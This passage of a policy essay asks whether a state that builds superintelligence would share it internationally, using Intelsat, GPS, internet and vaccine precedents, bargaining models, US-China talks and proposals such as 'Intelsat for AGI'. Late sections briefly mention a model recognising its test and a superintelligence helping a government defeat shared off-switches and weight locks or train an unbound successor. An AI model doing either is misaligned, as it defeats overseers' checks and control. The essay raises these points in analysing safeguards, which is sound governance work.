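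Forethought judges that early Intelsat achieved most of its aims, and the evidence for speed and global coverage is good. Intelsat's promise to poor countries was less secure. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and because its rules barred it from charging different prices, poor countries paid less too. Rich countries lost interest in paying for this arrangement, and after the Cold War the United States no longer needed satellites to win other countries' support.

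### The internet

The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, paid for the Arpanet, which linked its first two computers in California in 1969. In 1974 Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published a method for connecting different networks. It became TCP/IP, the protocols (shared technical rules) that the internet still uses. They didn't patent it, and ARPA paid for a version that universities could install on their computers. The agency had a military reason to make the protocols work with any network, since the armed forces used many incompatible ones, including radio and satellite links.

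The Pentagon moved its operational traffic to a separate network in 1983. The US National Science Foundation then built a national backbone, the high-capacity lines that join smaller networks. The foundation barred ordinary business traffic until Congress loosened the rules in 1992. It shut the backbone down in April 1995 and left private companies to carry the traffic.

European governments and telephone companies spent years developing an official alternative to TCP/IP. Even the American government began requiring its agencies to buy equipment that supported the alternative. But TCP/IP already worked, cost nothing to adopt, and connected each new user to everyone already on the network. Most countries joined. Those that distrusted American influence, such as China, used the same protocols but controlled what their citizens could see.

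The US government kept authority over domain names for much longer. Many French internet addresses end in ".fr", and computers use a central list called the root zone to find out where to look them up. After 1998 a non-profit company in California, ICANN, managed this list under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which had to approve every change. In theory, the government could have removed a whole country's addresses. It never did, but other governments objected to its having this power, and several demanded international control at a United Nations summit in 2005.

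The Commerce Department said in 1998 that it would end its role overseeing the internet's domain name system by September 2000, but it kept the role for another 16 years. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, which showed how American agencies collected data from American internet companies, made the arrangement harder to defend. In 2014 the department agreed to give up the role on condition that no other government or group of governments took its place. Senator Ted Cruz tried to stop the handover and four states sued, but the department's contract with ICANN ended on 1 October 2016. ICANN is under American law and American companies run many of the most important internet services, so the United States still has considerable influence, and Snowden's leaks showed how valuable that can be.

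### Covid-19 vaccines

Governments paid much of the cost of developing Covid-19 vaccines and took on much of the risk. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, cost about $18 billion, including roughly $2.5 billion to develop and test Moderna's vaccine and buy the first 100 million doses. Germany gave BioNTech, Pfizer's partner, up to €375 million, and Britain supported the vaccine from Oxford University and AstraZeneca.

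In December 2020 President Trump ordered that Americans should come first. On 9 April 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) reported how countries had used the first 700 million doses:

| | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all doses | Over 87%, including upper-middle-income countries | 0.2% |
| People who had received a dose | Almost 1 in 4 | 1 in more than 500 |

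By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, compared with under 10% in low-income ones. COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, had aimed to deliver 2 billion doses that year. It did not deliver its first billion until January 2022, partly because India stopped exporting vaccines in the spring of 2021, when its own epidemic was at its worst.

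Money mattered as well as nationality. Canada had not developed any of the leading vaccines, but it signed contracts for up to ten doses per person and vaccinated its people long before most poor countries could. Being an ally of a vaccine-producing country did not guarantee early doses. American factories supplied Americans first, so Canada's early doses came from Europe. In March 2021, Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia.

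The United States began sharing its Covid vaccines widely once it had enough for itself. In May 2021, when about half of American adults were fully vaccinated, President Biden promised to send 80 million doses abroad, and his government later donated hundreds of millions more. The companies kept their manufacturing knowledge. Moderna said it would not enforce its patents during the pandemic, but it did not teach others how to make the vaccine, so a WHO-backed laboratory in Cape Town had to work out its own version from published information. China exported more than a billion doses of its vaccines, and Russia sold its own to dozens of countries.

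### Why did some open further than others?

Much of the difference in how far nations opened their technologies comes from how much the builder loses when others use what it built, whether it can keep something better for itself, and whether rivals can make their own.

| | Does foreign use cost the builder much? | What could it keep? | Could rivals build their own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | No, except that enemies can use it too | An encrypted signal, and the power to jam the open one | Yes, though Galileo's first services came only in 2016 |
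| Intelsat | Not much, since members paid for their share | Separate military satellites | Western Europe couldn't in 1964 but could by the 1980s |
| Internet | No, and new users make it more useful | A separate military network, and authority over domain names until 2016 | Yes, but most preferred to join |
| Vaccines in early 2021 | Yes, since a dose sent abroad was one fewer at home | The first doses and the manufacturing knowledge | A few countries could |

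The best explanation for why vaccines were different is that a dose sent abroad can't be used at home, whereas a million new users don't weaken the GPS signal. Governments were willing to share vaccines when supplies grew.

A superintelligence would have both kinds of product, since its designs would be easy to copy but its computing time would be scarce. If it could do the work of 100 million geniuses, the number Amodei imagined in June, there would be one genius for every three or four Americans if it served only them, but one for every 80 people if it served everyone in the world equally. Americans would lose 96% of their share. The vaccine case suggests that the builder would therefore keep most of the computing time at first, and share more as computers became cheaper. The builder would have less reason to keep harmless designs to itself, unless it could sell them.

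GPS suggests that the builder would give foreigners a weaker version and keep the strongest one for its armed forces. But it might not be able to keep a large gap between the two. Civilians corrected the errors in GPS by measuring them with a receiver at a known location, and outsiders could similarly use distillation, training their own AI on the weaker version's answers to improve it.

GPS is also open partly because of a technical limit that AI doesn't have. The satellites broadcast to everybody and can't identify who receives the signal, so the armed forces couldn't give Boeing an accurate signal and Airbus a poor one in the same city. American companies that wanted better accuracy had to argue for giving it to everyone. The owner of an AI that people use remotely can check their identity, so it could charge foreigners more or cut off one country without affecting users at home. Publishing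 the model's weights would be more like publishing TCP/IP, since nobody could take them back, but a government that feared misuse would probably not publish them.

The Intelsat case suggests that rivals get better terms when they can threaten to leave. Europe had little choice in 1964 but much more by 1969, when it had its own satellite programmes. GPS offers some support for this too. The Pentagon stopped adding deliberate errors to the civilian signal nearly six years early, after Europe had proposed Galileo, although Clinton gave as his reason that this would best serve transport safety, science and business worldwide. Hein quotes an American colleague who called Galileo "the best investment in GPS" because competition had produced so many improvements.

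With superintelligence, a threat to build a rival would be credible only if the rival could be finished in time. Galileo took about 17 years from the Commission's proposal to its first services. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of one to three years could be decisive, a rival that took 17 years would come too late. The American negotiators in 1964 also expected their technological lead to shrink, so they lost little by promising to renegotiate. Forethought points out that a state whose dominance was growing would be less willing to make such a promise. Foreign countries could still have some leverage while the system was being built, because the United States relies on Taiwan for advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them. They would lose much of it once the builder had enough chips.

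### Are these cases a fair sample?

GPS and the internet are famous partly because so many people use them. Anyone who looks for national technologies that spread across the world will find the ones whose owners let them spread, so a fair estimate of how often states share must also count the technologies they kept to themselves.

Congress has banned foreign sales of the F-22 stealth fighter since 1998, even though Japan, a close ally, wanted to buy it. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept the discovery secret until 1997, but American academics found the method independently and published it in 1976, so secrecy delayed public use by only a few years. By 1997, companies were already using it to protect payments on the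 web. Nobody knows how many similar discoveries are still secret.

The successful cases also had less at stake. The United States could share civilian GPS without giving another country the power to defeat it, and the encrypted signal it kept was not enough to let it rule everyone else. Atomic weapons came closer to giving a country that kind of power, and the United States shared them much less.

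The three openings were all American and began during the Cold War, when the United States was competing for the sympathy of other countries and so had a reason to look generous. Reagan's GPS offer came in a statement condemning the Soviet Union, and Intelsat was partly a way to reach developing countries first. A state whose superintelligence had removed its last serious rival would no longer have that reason to share.

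## Why would a state that paid for the system let it serve everyone?

A state has clear reasons to keep a superintelligence for itself, even before it has beaten its rivals. Taxpayers would expect a return on their money. Foreigners can't vote, so a politician who gave them a share would gain few supporters and might lose many. Once the state had a decisive strategic advantage, it also wouldn't need anything other countries could offer in return for a share.

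The taxpayers' claim is the weakest of these. Companies have paid for most AI development so far, and their models learned from text that people in many countries wrote. Even when taxpayers do pay, they don't always keep the results to themselves. The US government spends more than $45 billion a year on medical research, and it requires the scientists it funds to let anyone in the world read their papers for free. But research papers cost almost nothing to share and rarely help an enemy, so voters' tolerance for sharing them is little evidence that they would accept sharing a superintelligence.

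### Insurance against losing

Until one state wins the race to superintelligence, each risks losing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the United States and China could therefore agree in advance that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might accept because a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to each than a 20% chance of getting everything.

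Whether the guarantee is worth more depends on how a state values each increase in its share. Suppose getting everything is worth 1. A state that values a share at its square root gains most from the first increases, which pay for food, medicine and safety, while a state that values a share at its square gains most from the last increases, which bring dominance.

| How the state values its share | Value of a sure 20% | Value of a 20% chance of everything | Smallest sure share it accepts if it has a 70% chance of winning | Smallest sure share it accepts if it has a 30% chance |
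|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the share | 0.45 | 0.20 | 49% | 9% |
| In proportion to the share | 0.20 | 0.20 | 70% | 30% |
| Square of the share | 0.04 | 0.20 | 84% | 55% |

MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim is true only in the top row. If two states value their share by its square root and have 70% and 30% chances of winning, they would together accept as little as 58% of the total, leaving 42% to bargain over. Two states that value their share proportionally would gain nothing from a deal. Two states that care mainly about dominance would together demand more than 100%, so they would race. But a dominance-seeking leader could make a deal with a cautious laggard, since the leader would want at least 84% and the laggard would accept 9%.

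The index of relative risk aversion measures how quickly extra income loses value. It is 0 for a state that values resources in proportion to their amount, and 0.5 for one that values them by the square root of their amount. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people usually score above 1, and American guidelines for cost-benefit analysis adopted 1.4 in 2023. Suppose a state has a 70% chance of getting 95% of everything and would otherwise get 5%. With an index of 1.4, it would accept a guaranteed share as low as 26% instead of taking that gamble, compared with 56% for the square-root state. But these estimates describe people's attitudes to their own income, and a government may care more about who is in charge.

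Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If two square-root states each believe they have a 70% chance of winning, together they demand 98% of the total, and a deal is barely possible. If each believes it has a 75% chance, they demand 112%, and no deal is possible.

The danger of racing makes a deal easier to reach. Suppose racing carries the 15% risk of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues assume, a deal would remove that risk, and each state considers catastrophe as bad as getting nothing. Two proportional states would then accept a deal that gave them 85% of the benefits between them. Two dominance-seekers would still demand more than 100% between them unless the risk reached about 48%.

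A share of power is also harder to guarantee than a share of wealth, because a state with 20% of the world's power is safe only if the state with 80% can't take that 20%. The deal would have to protect the loser's independence as well as send it money.

Even if a deal served the nation, its leaders might not want it. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American governing party is also trying to keep the presidency, which can lead it to make short-term decisions that hurt the country in the long term. If a president promised China a share, opponents could attack the promise long before anyone knew whether it was wise.

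### Would vast wealth make sharing cheap?

A rich enough state might lose very little by sharing. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom make a related argument in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), about how humans might divide resources with AI systems that can have good or bad lives. They suggest that if AI made the world many orders of magnitude richer, humans could receive 0.01% of all resources and still get most of what they wanted. The engineer Eric Drexler applied similar reasoning to rival powers in his talk "Paretotopian Goal Alignment", arguing that when the possible gains are enormous, each side does better by reaching them safely than by fighting for a bigger share.

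Suppose the builder now has a quarter of the world's income and superintelligence multiplies the world's income by 100. If the builder kept everything, it would be 400 times as rich. If it gave 10% to everyone else, it would be 360 times as rich, and the others would be about 13 times as rich. If each doubling of income benefits the builder equally, keeping everything gives it 8.6 doublings and sharing gives it 8.5.

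That result depends on the assumption about doublings. Under the square-root rule, a builder that gives away 10% of its wealth loses about 5% of the value it gets from that wealth, however rich it becomes. Giving away the same share becomes a smaller sacrifice as wealth grows only if people's wants are easier to satisfy than that rule implies.

The record of foreign aid is discouraging because it shows that a country that can afford to give more won't necessarily do so. American income per person has more than doubled since 1970, after adjusting for inflation, but the share of national income that the government gives in aid fell from about 0.3% in 1970 to 0.24% in 2023.

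Some of the things states want also don't become more plentiful as the world gets richer:

- **Rank.** Only one state can be the most powerful. In a 1998 survey, mostly of people at Harvard's school of public health, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked whether respondents would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the smaller income.
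- **Territory.** China claims Taiwan, and no amount of growth would let both Beijing and an independent government in Taipei rule it.
- **Security.** A rival that becomes 13 times richer can buy more weapons. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states worry about a rival's gains when the rival could use them in a war, and worry much less when war is too costly to be worth fighting.

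If superintelligence made defence much easier than attack, Powell's reasoning implies that its owner could safely let others grow rich. If it made attack easier, even a satisfied state might try to keep everyone else weak. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a state could do this without taking anything from anyone. The first country to build industry in space could use the resources there to become overwhelmingly stronger than any other, while everyone on Earth remained at least as rich as before.

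### Keeping rivals calm and partners willing

A promise to share could also protect the project, because a rival that expects a decent outcome has less reason to sabotage it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that trailing states might agree to let the leader keep its lead if they believed they would share in the power and benefits. The leader would then have more time to make its system safe.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, if the frontrunner has a lead of 0.2, promising the loser half the value of winning would lower the laggard's threshold for joining a pause from about 3.6 to about 1.3. The promise would therefore help most with a rival that is well behind and tempted to cut corners.

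Partners can also contribute what the builder lacks. Eight countries helped pay to develop the American F-35 fighter, and in return their companies received work on it and their air forces could buy it. The United States kept control of the software's source code, although Britain, the largest foreign contributor, had asked for more access.

These motives favour countries that can harm the project or supply something it needs. China, Taiwan and the Netherlands qualify, but Malawi doesn't. A state that shared only for these reasons might have generous arrangements with a dozen countries and none with the poorest hundred.

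### What voters, staff and leaders want

A state might let the system serve people in Malawi for moral reasons. In surveys on AI, pollsters have mostly asked about safety, jobs and regulation, so there is little direct evidence of whom people want a superintelligence to serve. Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Someone who agrees could want the finished system either to put Americans first or to serve everyone.

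Polls about other scarce or costly goods are the closest evidence of what voters would want. In early 2021, when Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, about two-thirds of Americans told the Pew Research Center that the United States should make sure it had enough for its own people first, even if people in developing countries had to wait longer. This suggests most voters would support a national mandate while the system's computing time was scarce, but it is weaker evidence about designs that are easy to copy.

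People support global redistribution more than foreign aid budgets suggest. Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch surveyed people about a worldwide carbon price that would pay every adult on Earth the same amount. About three-quarters of Europeans and just over half of Americans supported it, even though it would cost the typical person in a rich country money. The researchers checked whether people were hiding their real views to look good and found no evidence of it. Still, it is easier to support a policy in a survey than to vote for a politician who will raise your energy bills.

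American voters also overestimate how much their country gives in foreign aid. In surveys by KFF, a health research organisation, the average respondent thinks aid takes about a quarter of the federal budget. The true figure is about 1%, and when KFF told people this in 2025, the share who thought the country spent too much on aid fell from 58% to 34%. A leader who wanted to share the system might therefore do better to state the cost than to hide it, as long as the cost was small.

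Many AI researchers have publicly endorsed the view that superintelligence should benefit all humanity. The Asilomar principles, which researchers and others drew up at a conference in California in 2017, include a version of Bostrom's common good principle that explicitly rejects serving one state or organisation. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

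Staff have sometimes forced their employers to act on such views. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. But the Pentagon continued the work with other companies, including Palantir. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect researchers to lose most of their influence once AI automates their work, because their leaving would then do a company less harm.

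Leaders' motives may matter more because there are so few leaders. President George W. Bush proposed the American programme against HIV when few voters were demanding it, partly because he believed the country had a moral duty to act. Presidents are similarly free to be selfish, as the 2025 aid cuts showed.

### Why would the winner keep its promise?

The room for an insurance deal shrinks as the outcome becomes clearer. The table shows this for two square-root states:

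| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest sure share the leader accepts | Smallest sure share the rival accepts | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

Once a state has won, it has no loss left to insure against. If it had promised its rival 30% of the winnings, keeping the promise would reduce the value of its own share from 1 to 0.84, or to 0.49 if it cared mainly about dominance. It would therefore do better to break the promise unless something punished it. An insurance company pays after a fire because a court can make it pay, but no court could force a state with a decisive strategic advantage to keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the winner would no longer have an incentive to share power.

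Powerful states sometimes share without any obligation. In 1948, when the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, it began giving Western Europe aid that eventually came to about $13 billion. But American officials feared that poverty would help communist parties win power there, and the Soviet Union was already a serious rival, so the aid doesn't show what a state without rivals would do.

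The loser might instead keep the means to punish a breach. The two states could divide the computers or the chip supply so neither could run the most powerful system alone, or build their systems at the same pace so neither got far enough ahead to take everything. These arrangements work only while each side needs what the other holds. A leader could secretly build a second chip supply and then break the deal.

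The states could also build the promise into the system. Both would approve the model specification, monitor the training and test the result, so that the finished AI would carry out the sharing even if the winning government changed its mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that governments could make treaties more easily if they could verify that an AI followed its specification, because they would know how it would behave in almost any situation. They also think advanced AI might allow agreements that nobody could revoke.

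Checking would be difficult, since a model may recognise the test. The winner might also train another system that isn't bound by the promise, so the loser would need to inspect all the winner's large computers, not just the AI in the treaty. If an agreement couldn't be revoked, a mistake in it would be permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse say such agreements could last indefinitely even if both sides came to regret them.

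### The US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue"

The United States and China could discuss such a bargain in their official talks on AI, though they have used these mainly to talk about safety. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start the talks, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

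Talks resumed under President Trump. After his visit in May 2026, China confirmed that there would be a formal dialogue, and officials discussed AI alongside trade just before Xi came to Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive. After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's "risks and benefits", which would meet again by November. It also announced a channel for reporting serious incidents, but neither side explained which incidents would count, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

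On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, but warned that "our interests will not always coincide" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In its own account, China said that AI should remain under human control but didn't mention specific limits on weapons (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti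 nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, in Czech). Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more operations, but neither government has said how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Trump said he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When an interviewer asked what those would be, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. At the same summit, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

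None of these announcements covers how the two countries would divide the gains from a superintelligence or what the winner would owe the loser. The closest issue is China's access to American AI models and chips, which Brookings lists among those the Dialogue still has to settle. Some Americans oppose concessions on either. The Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026) argued before the September summit that the United States should avoid agreements that trade lasting strategic advantages for temporary diplomatic gains. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions and extended them to data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

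Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead and that China is probably "many years behind" in chips. Officials who believe this will rate America's chance of winning highly, and if they put it at 90%, even two cautious states would have only 18% left to bargain over. China's best leverage may be minerals. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, China had suspended until late November its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules. Chipmakers use all three minerals, so China could use the threat of restoring the ban to bargain for more chips now, but that wouldn't bind an American government that had already won.

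## What could a leading coalition offer other nations, and could they trust it?

A coalition that leads in AI most needs other countries' help before it has won. It may want them to withhold chips from its rivals, regulate their own companies or stop building competing systems. In return, it can share the benefits of its AI, power over the AI, or both.

Benefit sharing leaves a country better off but no better able to resist the provider. If the coalition lets Kenyan clinics use its AI to diagnose patients, Kenyans will be healthier, but the coalition can end the service whenever it likes. Kenya would gain power if it got a vote on the model specification, or a copy of the weights to run on its own computers. Sharing benefits is not always distinct from sharing power, because a large enough gift of money could pay for an army, and the chips that run a hospital's software can also help train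 a rival model. A provider that wants to keep all the power can offer an older model, or one that does a single job, and monitor how people use it.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, lists three things a country could share: the resources for building AI, such as computing power and skilled people; access to finished systems; and money. It also identifies three motives for sharing: helping poorer countries grow faster, helping them control their own technology, and gaining an advantage for the leading states. These motives can conflict. A leading state that wants loyal partners may be glad if they depend on its AI, while a partner that wants control of its own technology would rather have chips.

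### Four published offers

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed an entente strategy in which democracies would combine military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits with more and more countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition’s strategy to promote democracy", as *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes him. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace. Countries that refused would become more and more isolated. The article adds that democracies would use the same AI to defeat autocracies' censorship and help democratise them. China's government would therefore be accepting these benefits from people who openly hoped to end its rule, which makes the offer much less attractive to the country it is mainly meant to win over.

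*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that a coalition's members regulate their most powerful AI for safety, share its benefits, and stop non-members from undercutting them. The benefits could include cheap access to models, computing time, help in adapting models to local needs, and cash. O'Keefe wants the countries receiving them to take the lead in saying what they need. A member that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and software, which is a serious threat because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

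Belfield (2024) goes further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposing to bar any state without certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips. He notes that many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies, while each type of equipment that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting foreigners buy shares in the company that builds AGI. His example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone in the world could buy the first class, while the others might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI. He says the numbers are illustrative and that both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely. But if, say, 90% of the shares were in the lowest class, 9%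 in the middle and 1% in the highest, holders of the lowest class would get 90% of the profits and less than 8% of the votes.

Bostrom argues that even this would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8% of humanity. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and only by them. People without savings would own nothing in either case, though he hopes that governments, pension funds and charities would buy shares for them. One reader, who says he turned down a chance to invest early in Anthropic, objected that the plan would legitimise a huge windfall for the founders and early investors of companies that had made the world more dangerous.

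MacAskill proposes an international project that he calls "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It shares more formal power than the others:

| | What other countries would get | What say they would have | What they would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's entente (2024) | A share of AI's benefits | None over the AI itself | Support the coalition, or stop competing with it |
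| O'Keefe | Cheap access, computing time, training or cash | A voice in the safety standards and in the terms of sharing | Regulate their own AI and help to enforce chip controls |
| Bostrom | Profits in proportion to their shares | Votes that depend on the class of share | Buy shares, and accept safety rules to get more votes |
| MacAskill | Profits, cheap access and promises about sovereignty | Votes for members that invest | Not train the most powerful models without permission |

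### How "Intelsat for AGI" would work

The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out to make China more likely to join later. The project would hire one or more AI companies, pay for training runs perhaps 3 to 10 times larger than they would otherwise attempt, and eventually build superintelligence. Members would stop training competing models.

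The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that follow the project's rules, with half divided equally and half by population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Only countries could vote, and their votes would be proportional to their equity.

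MacAskill concedes that the founders are unrepresentative and that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world. He thinks it may still be the only feasible way to keep one nation from making all the decisions, since the United States would probably refuse a smaller share. He says the plan is almost certainly wrong in its details.

### Who could pass or block a decision?

An ordinary decision needs a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block one alone. A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Major decisions include choosing the company, deploying a model, releasing its weights, amending the treaty, judging whether a country is in good standing, and setting limits on the model specification.

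If countries bought the whole 23% and every share had a vote, the United States and the eight other founders would have 67%, just above the two-thirds they need, and all other countries would have 33%, just too little to block them. Even if China bought everything on sale, it could not stop a decision by itself. The United States could veto any major decision because the rest have only 48%, and any four founders could also veto one because only five would be left in favour.

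The two-thirds vote would restrain the United States much less if companies bought the shares on sale, because their shares carry no votes. The 10% set aside for countries in good standing may not carry votes either, since MacAskill lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership. The American share of the votes that countries could actually cast would then rise:

| Who can vote besides the founders | American share of votes | Extra votes the United States needs for two-thirds |
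|---|---|---|
| Countries holding both the 10% and the 23% | 52% | 14.7 points |
| Only countries that bought the 23% | 58% | 8.9 points |
| Only countries holding the 10%, because companies bought the 23% | 67.5% | None |
| Nobody, because companies bought the 23% and the 10% has no votes | 78% | None |

In the last two cases, only the rule that six founders must agree would limit the United States on major decisions. MacAskill includes this rule in his summary but leaves it out of his draft treaty, probably by mistake. Under the draft, the United States alone might be able to set the limits on the system's goals.

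The draft treaty says these limits should, for example, prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Under the founders' rule, an American president who wanted to remove that limit would need five other founders to agree. MacAskill and Hadshar assume that each leader has an independent 20% risk of being authoritarian. On that assumption, the chance that the American leader and at least five of the other eight are all authoritarian is about 0.2%, compared with 20% if the United States can decide alone. If there is also a 10% chance that a common cause determines every leader's character, the figure with the rule rises to about 2%.

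However, only the "fundamental aspects" of the specification count as major. The detailed wording would apparently be an ordinary decision, so the United States could write it. The United States might accept a rule against loyalty to one country but tell the system to serve American customers first when computing time is short. Other members would need a reliable way to argue that such a change is fundamental, and if that question were also an ordinary decision, the United States would decide it too.

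### What happens to countries outside it?

A country can be in good standing without joining, provided it doesn't train a model using more than 10²⁷ calculations without the project's permission and doesn't attack members, including through hacking. In return it would get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the models, the right to trade in products made with AI, a fair share of newly valuable resources, and a promise that members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty. Only members could buy the most advanced chips.

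If the project made $10 trillion a year in profit and all 193 members of the United Nations were in good standing, Malawi would receive about $3.9 billion, or roughly $180 per person. That is about a third of the average income there today. The American share would be about $15,000 per person. The payment would transform Malawi's finances, but it would continue only as long as the founders judged Malawi to be in good standing.

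A country that refused would get no profits, no access, and no promise about its sovereignty, and members would cut it out of all trade related to AI. In a world where AI did most of the work, that might mean nearly all trade.

### What stops the leader from taking it back?

Britain's experience in 1946 shows that a partner can lose its share soon after a project succeeds. MacAskill's proposed treaty adds to this risk because it would be temporary, and its members would agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. If a lead of one to three years is decisive, as Aschenbrenner expects, the United States might not need anyone's agreement by then. Partners would do better to settle the permanent terms before AGI exists, while they can still withhold chips, machines and researchers.

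Bostrom trusts property law more than treaties, which Congress can override. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue. He also expects rich and influential Americans who own shares to oppose a seizure. As an example of a broken treaty, he cites the government's 1868 promise that the Sioux would keep the Black Hills of South Dakota, which it seized in 1876–77 after prospectors found gold there. The Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million in 1980, and they have refused the money because they want the land.

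But the Sioux won that case under the Fifth Amendment, so the example also shows the weakness of the protection Bostrom prefers. The court awarded them money a century after they lost their land, but didn't return the land. Foreigners who lost their shares in a superintelligence might likewise receive dollars from a government that now had complete control of it. Bostrom acknowledges that property law also wouldn't stop the government from banning exports of the best products.

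Physical controls don't depend on courts. Bostrom describes an off-switch that several countries share. Each country holds a secret key and regularly sends the data centres a signed message, and the machines run only while enough messages arrive. If nine founders held keys and the machines needed four messages, any six founders could stop them by withholding their messages, but five could not. This is safer than sending an order to stop, because a government that wanted to keep the machines running could block the order by cutting the cables.

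MacAskill would give the leaders of all nine founding countries access to off-switches and put half the computers outside the United States. How well the switches work as a safeguard depends on how many leaders must agree to use one. If one were enough, anyone who stole New Zealand's key could halt the project, and if all nine had to agree, the United States could block a shutdown meant to restrain it.

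He would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could read them unless six founders agreed. Cryptographers can already divide a key so that any six of nine pieces rebuild it and five reveal nothing. This protects a stored model better than a running one, because the founders have to unlock the model to use it, and whoever controls the building could then try to copy the weights from the computers' memory. Chips that unlock the weights internally and never release them would make copying harder, but the partners would have to trust the chips' designers, who are mostly American. Washington may dislike the scheme because six of the other founders could unlock the model without the United States and run it on their half of the computers.

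Locks like these would probably fail against a superintelligence that obeyed the leader. It could look for flaws in them, design new chips without them, or help train a successor for which no partner held a key. The locks are most useful earlier, before the system can do these things and while the partners can still stop the machines at the first sign of cheating.

A limit in the AI's own goals could last longer. If the developers had successfully trained the AI not to be loyal to any one country, it would refuse to help a government break the locks, even if it became more capable. The locks would make it harder for the government to retrain the AI. Partners would still face the same inspection problems as in the insurance bargain between the United States and China.

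The leader could make its offer more believable by delivering some benefits early, because it can't take back a drug formula, a power station or a trained engineer. But a partner could also keep these benefits after breaking the agreement itself. O'Keefe worries that a country could take computers and model weights and then leave the agreement. The easiest things to hand over are therefore those that are valuable but of little use for building AI or weapons, such as vaccines and systems for detecting new diseases.

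### Coercion, dependence and earlier schemes

A conditional offer can be a threat. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to push weaker ones into policies against their interests. One test is whether a country that refuses the offer ends up worse off than it was entitled to be. Denying a country cheap AI only withholds a favour. The promise to respect its sovereignty is different, because the United Nations Charter already forbids members to use force against other states' territory or independence. MacAskill's project would make this promise only to countries that comply, so it would be making them earn something they already have a right to.

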